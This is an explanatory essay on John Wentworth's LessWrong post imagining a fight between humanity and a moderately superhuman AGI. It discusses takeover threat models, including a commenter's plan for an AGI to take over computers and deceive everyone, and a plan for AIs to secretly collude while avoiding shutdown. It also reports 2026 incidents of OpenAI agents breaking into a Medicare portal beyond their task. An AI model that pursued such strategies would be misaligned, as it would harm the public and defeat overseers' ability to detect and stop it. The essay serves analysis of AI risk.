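# John Wentworth's "What Would a Fight Between Humanity and AGI Look Like?"

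## What Wentworth's post says

*What Would a Fight Between Humanity and AGI Look Like?* is a short essay that the AI researcher John Wentworth published on the web forum LessWrong on 5 April 2022. It tells three stories, about a game of laser tag, a medieval war and a run of bizarre disasters. Wentworth wanted to convey what it would be like to fight an opponent smarter than people, though he did not expect such a fight to happen.

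Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview from the following month, the host Daniel Filan introduced him as an independent researcher who was trying to formalise abstraction. *The Plan 2025 Update*, one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, still centres on that aim. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, hosts much of the argument about AI risk. Its readers vote on posts and comments, and in May 2026 Wentworth ranked fourth among all users by karma, the site's total of those votes.

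AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. A misaligned AGI pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The AGI in Wentworth's post is "moderately superhuman", meaning smarter than people, but not so much smarter that people lose instantly by definition. He does not explain why it would be hostile. His readers would have inferred the reason from two ideas long familiar on the forum. The "orthogonality" thesis is that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, good or bad. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to stop others from interfering.

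### An odd week to publish

On 1 April the team behind the site had announced, in *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, that it would pay users a dollar for every point their new posts and comments earned, up to 600 dollars per user. "Good Heart" is a pun on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. The announcement was partly an April Fools' joke, but the money was real. On 2 April the team extended the scheme to the end of 7 April as "Good Heart Week", hoping that people would finish their unfinished drafts, and soon decided to pay three times as much for points on posts as for points on comments.

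Wentworth's post therefore appeared while votes were worth cash. As part of the joke, the moderators had already "fined" his account 1,000 tokens for a supposed voting ring with another user, then reduced the fine to 50. He published at least five posts in the first five days of April, on subjects that included the cost of college and kosher hot dogs. Nothing in the AGI post connects it with the payments, but its score probably doesn't mean much. Archive listings from different dates show 109 and 112 points, with 20 comments.

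The other, gloomier event of that week was Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He published it just after midnight on 2 April, Universal Time, when it was still April Fools' Day in California. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit he founded. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should judge their efforts by how much they raised the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance counts for about one "bit", whether it goes from one in a thousand to two in a thousand or from one in a million to two in a million. So work could still be worth doing for someone who expected humanity to fail. Many readers wondered whether he meant it. Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and one of the answers were part of the joke.

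The debate was still going when Wentworth posted. A day later, Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted Yudkowsky's bleak premises for the sake of argument but objected to the mindset, which he found demotivating. Wentworth doesn't mention the debate, but he was writing for people who had spent three days discussing whether humanity was doomed, which may be why he could state his own expectation of defeat in just one sentence.

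### The condition attached to the stories

Wentworth begins by saying that he mostly imagines "there is no fight" and humanity is gone overnight. He considers a fight only in case humanity proves more resilient than he expects and the AGI, for some reason, does not immediately "foom". Foom is forum slang for an AI improving itself very fast, within days or hours.

The stories cover only the narrow range of cases where both conditions hold. If people are as fragile as Wentworth thinks, the first serious attack ends the fight. If the AGI does foom, it does not stay moderately superhuman for long, and comparisons with a better laser-tag player or a slightly better-informed engineer stop being useful. Wentworth repeats at the end that he expects humanity to lose overnight, so the disasters in his third story are not his forecast.

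### Laser tag and gunpowder

Wentworth recalls once playing laser tag against someone who would shoot from one spot and be moving by the time anyone turned to look. This player would circle round and shoot people from behind while they were still watching the old position. When people retreated, the player was already heading the same way. If they tried a surprise attack, the player saw where they were going and appeared somewhere else.

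Wentworth describes this as getting inside the opponent's "OODA loop", a phrase from US military doctrine. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that the strategist John Boyd described. Whoever is inside an opponent's loop acts before the opponent has understood the last move. This disorients the losing side, which keeps reacting to situations that have already passed. The player in the story moves quickly and also predicts where opponents will retreat, so can be waiting there when they arrive. The abilities Wentworth lists are noticing things, keeping track of the surroundings, predicting the opponent, making good decisions quickly and acting efficiently. He expects "even relatively weak AGI" to be very good at all of them.

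The medieval lord in the next story, by contrast, has plenty of time and can watch everything, but he can't recognize the threat. His enemy's technology is only slightly better than his own, with gunpowder but nothing modern. The lord sees a person dig a hole, pile dung over it, run water through the pile and later mix in coal and brimstone, which looks like the work of an alchemist or a witch doctor. He may be uneasy about mysterious activities in general, but a shaman's ceremony would make him just as uneasy, and nothing he knows singles out this one as deadly before the explosion.

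Better spies would not have saved him. Even with accurate reports of each step, he could not have foreseen the result, because he didn't know the chemistry that connected the two. Wentworth expects an AGI to have this kind of advantage too, because advancing technology is one of the main things anyone would want an AGI for. Whether speed and unfamiliar technology decide conflicts in this way is open to dispute, but Wentworth uses both in the story he is building up to.

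### The puppy, the cupcakes and the harvest

Wentworth writes that an AGI fighting humanity would do things that seemed random, bad things would happen, and by the time people had worked out one of them, another would be under way. The threat would not be obvious and frightening like a swarm of killer drones. His example is a single long, deliberately absurd paragraph in which nearly every detail serves a purpose.

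The story begins with the AGI throwing cupcakes at a puppy in a room kept at a very precise temperature. Like the dung heap, this is something anyone could watch without being able to interpret it. A few days later, civil war breaks out in Brazil. At some point a Buzzfeed article traces the war, through a series of surprising accidents, to a meme about a puppy and cupcakes. Within the story, the article is correct, but it is written tongue in cheek, so nobody takes it seriously or will act on it.

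Meanwhile, an unusually nasty flu kills two million people, about one person in four thousand. The toll is terrible but doesn't threaten the species. However, the dead are mostly the people who are best at handling emergencies, so the response to every later disaster is weaker. People are slow to notice the pattern because first responders are more exposed to infection than most, so nobody is surprised when they die.

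Next in the story, the Antarctic ice cap melts. The melting dominates the front page of every news source and distracts people from a sudden shift in the mix of nitrogen isotopes (variants of the element that differ in mass) in algae blooms. The mainstream news never reports this shift. Then the corn crop starts to fail, and the number of people the world's food supply can support drops by 70 percent overnight.

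Wentworth never explains how the isotopes relate to the harvest, or how the temperature of the room relates to the war. The omission suits his purpose because readers, like the lord, learn which sign mattered but still can't see why. However, the story cannot count as evidence that an AGI could do any of this, because it gives no mechanism that anyone could check.

The pace of the attack comes from the laser-tag game, since each disaster strikes while people are still puzzling over the last. The preparations that people can't interpret come from the gunpowder example. The AGI also goes further than the player or the technologist by picking off the people most able to respond and staging a continent-scale decoy.

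### What the picture is for

Wentworth gives his reasons in a closing paragraph. He thinks an intuitive picture of such a fight helps to inform intuitions about deception, military applications of weak AI, and the strategic importance of intelligence in general. He does not explain the connections, but the stories suggest some. In the third story, the AGI hardly lies, since the ice really has melted and the flu really is contagious, but it misleads people by controlling what they attend to. The laser tag story mostly shows skill at tracking, prediction and quick decisions, which a military system might have without being generally intelligent. The gunpowder story bears most directly on the value of intelligence, because a small lead in knowledge beats an opponent who can see everything and has a castle.

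These modest aims make the post hard to refute. Someone who finds the cupcakes ridiculous can still accept that being outthought would feel confusing. Wentworth gives no argument for his more consequential claim, that humanity would lose overnight.

### Why overnight?

The fullest statement of that view from the same period is Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022. Yudkowsky starts from the point that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. His example is AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He infers that an AGI might develop too fast for people to react.

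He then argues that a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, could work its way to overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure. In his example, the system persuades or bribes people who don't know whom they are working for, uses their help to make technology that humans don't yet have, and spreads it unnoticed before striking everywhere at once. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a really capable system would presumably find a better plan. He adds that people could not learn from this failure and try again, as engineers normally do, because it would kill everyone.

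In this account, "overnight" describes only the end. The preparation could take much longer, and people lose in a night because they didn't know anything was happening until then. Part of the apparent disagreement about speed is therefore about what people would notice.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the AGI in Wentworth's scenario, which is moderately superhuman and does not foom. Yudkowsky writes about systems with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers, and Wentworth's AGI might fall short of that. The Go example is also weaker than it looks, because a program can play millions of games against itself cheaply, while new technology has to work in a physical world where trials are slow and expensive. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty. He writes that no one could afford a million failed training runs at advanced engineering, so a system able to do it would have to generalise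 far beyond anything it had practised. The overnight view depends heavily on how well a somewhat superhuman system could generalise in this way, and in 2022 neither he nor Wentworth had a way to measure that.

### Four ways to lose

People who discuss Wentworth's post often run together several different outcomes:

- **Overnight loss** is defeat so quick that no fight takes place.
- **Open conflict** is a struggle in which people know that they are fighting an AI.
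- **Covert takeover** means that an AI deliberately gains power while people do not recognise what it is doing. *More Thoughts on the Human AGI War*, a later forum post, describes many slow, clandestine moves that never set off a collective alarm.
- **Gradual loss of control** means that human influence shrinks step by step through ordinary economic and political choices, with or without an AI that plans it. In a comment under another later post, *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI*, one reader imagines people simply becoming obsolete as AIs grow more autonomous and gain legal independence, with no coup and no coordinated scheme.

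Wentworth expects humanity to lose overnight, but he sets out to describe an open conflict. His third story only partly fits that description, because nothing suggests that the people reading about Brazil and the ice cap know an AGI is behind the news. In the other two stories, the laser-tag players know they are in a game and the lord knows he is at war. The third story resembles a covert takeover in that respect, but the AGI does not gain power by winning allies, money or offices. It only does damage until the food runs out.

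In each of Wentworth's three stories, an enemy intends to win and nobody hands anything over willingly. The post does not discuss the idea that people might give up control gradually because each step benefits them, which readers raised in the comments.

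## How speed and unfamiliar technology could defeat people

Wentworth imagines an opponent who strikes again before people have understood the last attack, and who builds things whose purpose they can't recognise. Both may be harder for an AGI than his laser tag and gunpowder examples suggest, because it might lack the advantages people have in those examples. A laser tag player can carry out a good idea in about a second, and the technologist in the medieval story already knows that his mixture will explode.

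### Why Boyd put orientation at the centre

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of conflict, described a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means working out what the observations mean. Each action changes the situation and gives people something new to observe. People often retell the cycle as a race that the quicker side wins.

In *The OODA Loop and Lean*, Richards and Rivera draw on Boyd's papers and the notes in the margins of his books to argue that treating the loop as a race leaves out its main part, orientation. Boyd put orientation in the middle when he sketched the loop in 1995. Genetic heritage, culture, experience and new information all shape it, and it guides what people look for and how they act, often without a separate decision. People who have grasped the situation are faster because they have less to work out. Richards and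 Rivera complain that military doctrine reduced the sketch to four sequential steps. Wentworth cites the doctrine, but his laser tag player is closer to Boyd's own idea, because the player wins largely by knowing where people will run.

Boyd saw the same thing in the car industry. He wrote in one margin that the Japanese were "totally inside Detroit OODA loop" because they understood both how Americans thought and how they themselves thought. General Motors could watch Toyota closely after the two opened a joint factory in 1984, but GM needed 15 years to take the lessons seriously, according to a radio report that Richards and Rivera cite. GM's managers were much like Wentworth's lord, who could watch every step but had the wrong ideas for making sense of it.

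When a side's responses fail because its opponent is inside its loop, that side can't easily tell whether the responses were wrong or just late. Boyd wanted to "generate uncertainty, confusion, disorder, panic, chaos" in an enemy, which is close to what Wentworth describes. Richards and Rivera give an example from business. In 1981, Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda in motorcycles. Honda brought out 113 new models in 18 months to Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha gave up. Honda could do this only because its factories could build whatever its designers thought of.

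Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay are sceptical that AI speeds up the whole loop. Their paper "Prediction and Judgment", which the website OODA Loop quotes at length, treats present-day AI as a cheaper and faster form of statistical prediction. They match prediction to Boyd's "orient" and judgment, which includes settling what one wants, to "decide". As prediction gets cheaper, good data and good judgment become more valuable, but both are scarce in war, partly because enemies have strong reasons to corrupt each other's data. The point about judgment applies poorly to Wentworth's AGI, which has its own goals and doesn't need a cabinet to agree on them. But the AGI would still need data, and some of it would take time to arrive. If it attacked the corn crop, for example, it would have to wait to see how the corn grew before it knew whether the attack was working.

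### A ten-day loop against a two-day loop

Suppose people need ten days to notice an attack, work out what it was, agree on a response and carry it out, while the AGI needs two days for the same cycle. If people observe the situation on day 0 and respond on day 10, the AGI will have moved on days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so people will be responding to a situation that is five moves old. If they worked twice as fast, they would still be two moves behind.

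Now suppose that each AGI move also needs a ten-day physical test, so its loop takes twelve days instead of two. The AGI moves on day 12, people respond on day 22, and the AGI moves again on day 24. People are now responding to the current situation, with two days to spare. Even if the AGI thought a thousand times faster, taking about three minutes instead of two days, its loop would still take slightly over ten days. If thinking takes time $T$, waiting takes $W$ and the AGI speeds up its thinking by a factor of $s$, the loop takes $T/s + W$, which is never less than $W$.

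The AGI could get around this delay in two ways. It could start a new test every two days, with five running at once, and so get a result every two days. That would restore the pace, but each move would rest on a twelve-day-old plan and succeed only if the AGI had correctly guessed what people would do in the meantime. It could also finish testing before it attacked, then use up a stock of prepared moves. Wentworth's third story makes the most sense if the AGI does this. The outcome would then depend mostly on how much the AGI could prepare before anyone objected.

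### Can an AGI do without trial and error?

The gunpowder story has three premises: the technologist knows something the lord does not, his preparations look harmless, and he needs few visible trials. The third matters because one small test explosion would have warned the lord. Wentworth doesn't defend any of these premises, but two months later forum readers argued over whether trials would be needed.

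In *Contra EY*, Nikita Sokolsky (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", particularly its example of an AGI that kills everyone with tiny self-copying machines. He thought Yudkowsky tacitly assumed that the AGI could get such machines right without the trial and error that human inventors need. Fast engineering usually builds on earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, but it could draw on decades of work in aviation. For technologies without such a base, Sokolsky counted 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft, 40 from relativity to the atomic bomb, and 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine. Because an AGI would at first need people to carry out its experiments, he estimated that it would depend on human labour for at least 30 years, though he expected it to win eventually.

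Sokolsky also quoted a reader who knew manufacturing. The reader wrote that no factory can switch to making arbitrary products on command, and that a new chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to get through a plant that already has the right machinery, which puts $W$ at months for that step alone.

The 30-year figure didn't hold up well. One reader pointed out that some 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, only about 15 years after the Wrights' first flight. Another asked why Sokolsky measured the atomic bomb's development from relativity, a fair complaint, since Einstein wasn't trying to build a bomb. Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. The delays in human inventions also include long stretches when hardly anyone was working on the problem. The most confident critic doubted that people would have even a year once an AGI could plan as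 well as most accountants. This critic promised a detailed rebuttal, but had apparently deactivated the account by the time another reader asked about it.

One commenter asked a more relevant question, which was how much an AGI learns from each experiment and how long each one takes. Another suggested that a clever system would choose experiments that looked innocent, preferably ones that benefited people. A third added that the ideal experiment would take five seconds on a hacked smart toilet and nobody would notice. Under either suggestion, the AGI could run many experiments as long as people didn't recognize them for what they were. Another reader accepted the need for trial and error and expected an AGI to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated, but thought secrecy might slow it down badly. The discussion around *We will be around in 30 years*, another forum post,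 raises the same worry by applying Yudkowsky's own argument to the AGI. It too would have to succeed on its first try, and it couldn't be sure that everything people had let it read about the world was true.

A commenter on Sokolsky's post argued that to replace experiments with perfect simulations, an AGI would need fast, exact solutions to problems that computer scientists believe have none. Engineers already trade accuracy for speed. The commenter mentioned an Nvidia tool that cut a three-hour calculation to three seconds with 94 percent accuracy, but said a designer would still want the slow version before sending anything to be manufactured. Opponents replied that the AGI could choose designs that are easy to predict and leave a margin for error. For example, if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5 percent, it could apply 10 percent more than it needs. Someone else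 objected that chemists still find certain catalysts by trial and error because they can't calculate which ones will work. A reader who simulates materials professionally said that exact calculations are hopelessly slow but approximations often work well.

The margin-for-error reply seems right but incomplete, because someone first has to measure that 5 percent. An AGI could take such numbers from the vast number of experiments people have already published. It would therefore need few trials for devices similar to what people have already measured, and more for less similar ones.

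The real history of gunpowder doesn't fit Wentworth's story well. Chinese alchemists discovered the mixture by the ninth century, and a text from around that time warns of experimenters who burned their hands and faces and even set their house on fire. Soldiers used it in fire arrows and other incendiary weapons long before they had guns, and China's enemies learned to use it too. Making large amounts was also hard to hide. In seventeenth-century England, the Crown's men dug up so many stables and dovecotes for saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, that their visits became a political grievance. Wentworth's technologist skips all this because other people had already done the experiments. An AGI could do the same if the decisive facts were already in the scientific literature and nobody had connected them.

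### Who would understand whom?

Starting a civil war with a puppy meme requires knowing how people will behave over weeks or months. One commenter under Wentworth's post doubted that AI would be good at this. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the training data. That data mostly comes in short pieces. Evolution tested human ancestors over whole lifetimes, so people may have inherited a feel for slow processes and for each other's hidden motives. The commenter therefore expected an AGI to pull off far fewer schemes like the puppy meme, relative to physical feats like melting the ice caps, than its general intelligence would suggest.

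A reply pointed out that developers also train AI on textbooks, scientific papers and personal stories from Reddit, and that a system able to model all this would know a lot about manipulating people and about long timescales. The first commenter answered by listing nearby objects they knew from experience, including a door, a flask and some honey, and said that words leave out details. The original comment had already conceded that an AI might copy its long-term models from humans.

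The reply about text is the stronger argument for ordinary persuasion, since people have written a great deal about their motives. It gives little support to the meme scenario, because books can explain why civil wars happen without letting anyone calculate which joke will start one through a series of accidents. The long comment on simulation made a similar objection to stories in which an AI controls whole societies. One answer was that the AI could avoid the unpredictable cases, keep backup plans and make small corrections. That is sensible, but corrections need feedback, so the AGI would again have to wait for people to react.

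Another reader thought the incomprehension would "go both ways", because people would be alien to an AGI that had grown up in a different enough virtual environment. Someone replied that even if both sides started equally ignorant, the AGI might learn faster and get inside the human loop first. Others noted that the AGIs people worry about have plenty of human examples to study, while people have very little experience of AGI. The first reader took this as a reason to fund work on safely different training environments. But that work has yet to be done, and systems trained on human writing do not start out as ignorant of people as people are of them. People can, however, copy a model and test it thousands of times, which no AI can do with humanity.

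### A surprise that people could check

In October 2026, AI systems made a discovery about 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science, that specialists had not expected. This discovery allows a partial test of the gunpowder story. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies every condition. With $n$ variables, trying every assignment takes up to $2^n$ attempts.

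The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough puzzles it is below $cn$, whatever $c$ is. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day after OpenAI's announcement, with a refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered.

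Specialists had trusted such conjectures partly because so many people had failed to break them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints two-year-old notes that cite this as a reason, though not mathematical evidence, for believing two related conjectures. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls thinking in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He says he failed to imagine that it would find proofs itself within five years. It is now hard to dismiss the premise that an AI could know something important that the experts don't.

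People caught up quickly, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI had arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the original. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that the statement OpenAI had checked in Lean was the intended one. He also worked out that the algorithm searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers everything a computer could ever store. So in practice, the argument that an AGI can't use simulation to avoid experiments still holds. The question of whether P equals NP, which that argument relied on, is still open.

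A proof is unusually easy to check because everything that matters is on the page. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader or a program can test it without trusting the author, and a mistake hurts nobody. A physical plan also depends on facts about materials, machines and people that nobody can settle on paper. Someone may have to carry out part of the plan to learn whether it works, and a hostile planner can lie about its purpose. The companies also wanted people to read these proofs. The episode is good evidence that AI can surprise experts, but we can't infer much from it about whether AI could hide a weapon from them.

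Checking a result is also easier than understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying every step of a difficult manuscript, then having no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it. Scott Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, wrote when the refutation appeared that he and his colleagues were still struggling to digest earlier AI results. A mathematician can rely on a checked proof without understanding it. The medieval lord also saw every step without grasping the point, but he had no tool like Lean for checking where the steps would lead.

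### Almost any run of disasters would fit

Researchers can partly investigate speed and technology by measuring how long tests take or how many failures come before a success. The third story is harder to test because it predicts confusion but no particular events. Its message would be the same if Brazil were Indonesia and the corn were rice. In early 2020, Australia was burning, locusts were swarming across East Africa, and a new virus was spreading that put medical workers at special risk. Someone looking for Wentworth's AGI could have read these events as signs of it. A quiet year would also fit the story, since the AGI might still be at the stage where it is in the room with the puppy.

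Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Baffling, overlapping disasters also happen without AGI, so seeing some should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that an AGI caused them. The same difficulty arises in military writing. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) imagines a "phantasmal war" in which American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other invisibly within hours, leaving people with ruined technology and no idea who won. If people can't perceive the fighting, they can't tell it from some other collapse.

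*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a forum copy of the AI company Mechanize's reply to its critics, makes a related complaint about arguments for doom in general, that there is no standard argument to respond to. This would be a fair complaint about the third story if Wentworth had offered the story as a forecast. The story's flu, which kills mainly the people who are best at handling emergencies, could be turned into a real test. An epidemiologist could compare first responders with other people who had the same exposure. If the first responders still died far more often, bad luck would be a poor explanation, though the death rates alone wouldn't be enough to identify who was responsible.

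## Whether an AGI would avoid an open fight

Wentworth's third story ends with a famine that nobody could overlook. Several commenters on his post thought a capable AGI would never let a conflict become that visible, because people who know they are under attack can still do a lot of damage.

### Winning without a war

One commenter argued that if all people agreed to fight the AGI, they could shut down the electric grid and attack the data centres it runs on. The AGI might hurt them badly in return, but the commenter couldn't see how it would win. Its best policy would therefore be to avoid giving humanity a reason to unite. The commenter thought this "fairly simple", since people like to join whoever is rich and powerful. Any remaining conflict would look like counter-terrorism, with the AGI and its human allies guarding against the few people it had failed to win over.

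The threat is probably weaker than this commenter assumed. A long blackout would also stop hospitals and water pumps, so many people would oppose one even if the AGI had never spoken to them, and the AGI could benefit from the resulting disagreement.

Another commenter asked why there would be a fight at all, when fighting wastes resources that the AGI could use. In the commenter's scenario, the AGI takes over the world's computers and then misleads everyone at once. A government has authority because people agree that it does, and they learn what others think largely through phones and computers. The news and messages from friends might all report that the mayor has been replaced, and the police, who have seen the same reports, might arrest the old mayor. It would then be hard to say who the mayor is. The commenter expected many people to realise that an AI was manipulating them, so the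 AI would confuse them about who was on its side. This was the slow plan, for an AGI that couldn't invent something quicker. It depends on first taking over nearly every computer, which the commenter thought wouldn't be too hard but gave no argument for.

The most elaborate proposal has the AGI create its own competitors by leaking its design to other countries or companies. Economic and military pressure would then push each human faction to hand more and more decisions to "its" AI. People who suspected their AI of being unsafe would still have a strong reason to keep it running, because it was helping them against other AIs that clearly meant them harm. Once AIs made or filtered every important decision, they would turn out to have been working together all along.

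This plan would deal with the threat of a shutdown, because no faction would want to switch off its AI first. But the AIs would have to collude for a long time without any faction noticing, while each faction retrained its own copy and watched it for disloyalty. Retraining might also change a copy's goals, which could turn the AGI's fake rivals into real ones.

### How easily can people be led?

These plans work only if people are fairly easy to lead, and the commenters disagreed about that. One pointed out that Hitler had gained control of a large part of the world's resources by talking to people, so an AI might not need to be much smarter than a human to do the same. But the commenter added that such attempts depend on enormous luck, so an AI might have to be far smarter than any person to succeed reliably.

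Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was then six weeks old, and another commenter offered Vladimir Putin as an example. The commenter wrote that Putin hadn't expected a long war and seemed to be improvising his propaganda, which portrayed Ukraine's Jewish president as a Nazi, yet it was working remarkably well. Others replied that Putin was already president and had spent more than 20 years building a loyal following. One of them could easily see how an AI that ran a country could kill everybody, but found it much less clear how a program assigned to raise Google's share price would reliably become president of Russia. Another noted that Putin had hurried to deny sending conscripts to the front, apparently because he feared the public's reaction.

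Putin had more freedom to act than that last reader thought. In September 2022 he called up 300,000 reservists, and although hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, he stayed in power. But he had police, courts and draft laws as well as propaganda, so the episode supports the view that keeping power is much easier than gaining it. An AGI would start without any of these, though it might not need to become president if it could make itself indispensable to a sitting one.

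### What experiments on persuasion have found

In 2022 the commenters had only historical examples to argue from, but researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The 56 elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. AI raised it by a further 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had done about eight hours of paid preparation.

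Coaching made little difference. Forty-three of the debaters returned, practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much information it could supply, which is closer to the popular idea of the OODA loop as a race than to Boyd's emphasis on understanding the opponent.

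In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy debates, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

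An AGI that wanted to stay unnoticed couldn't count on people sitting through a long argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people, randomly divided into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force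 anyone into such a conversation.

Tadepalli (2026) also argues, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's.

All this makes it less likely that an AGI could quietly persuade the public through argument. The commenter's story about the mayor relies instead on deceiving people about what has happened. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. There is less evidence about manipulation, partly because testing it on people is unethical. Linch describes a test in which researchers in Zurich secretly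 ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 percent of users, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

An AGI looking for allies would also need only a few people with access to money, machines or authority, without having to change average opinion. An experiment that measures the average shift among thousands of volunteers could easily miss those few. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is far less drastic than helping an AI against humanity.

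### Catching it early

One commenter was more hopeful about the time before a moderately superhuman AGI exists. An AI that was still less intelligent or slower than people might underestimate them, turn against them too soon and be caught. Or people might notice the first bizarre disaster and shut down the data centres faster than the AI expected. The commenter suggested that people working on AI governance set up an "off switch" for cloud computing (rented machines in data centres), with clear rules for when to use it.

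Incidents that the AI company OpenAI disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The company did not disclose all of them at first. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI released six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Fortune, 2026). By 16 October it had disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

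Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that on 18 June an agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the dates of what followed. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old records because of a different incident in July. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email the next day, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to describe the delays and worry in Canberra.

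These incidents were not takeover attempts. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent in the Medicare case was doing a health research task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But the case shows that an agent can break into a government system while working on an ordinary assignment, without wanting power.

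The record on detection only partly supports the hopeful commenter. The agent left traces, and OpenAI found them once it looked. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to look, and 96 days passed between the break-in and the government's first question to the company. An AI that was trying to hide would presumably be harder to find. Nobody can tell from these cases what share of incidents people catch, because OpenAI can publish only the ones someone has noticed.

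An off switch wouldn't shorten the eight weeks, since people have to notice a problem before they can respond, but it could shorten the time they then take to respond. Officials with ambiguous evidence would hesitate to shut down cloud computing because that would also disrupt banks and hospitals, and one forum writer expects the evidence to stay ambiguous until just before the end. Rules agreed in advance could allow a limited shutdown after a specific event, such as an agent copying itself to outside servers, without proof of the agent's intent. The shutdown still wouldn't stop any copy that the AGI had leaked to machines beyond the switch's reach.

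### Would it pay to make a deal?

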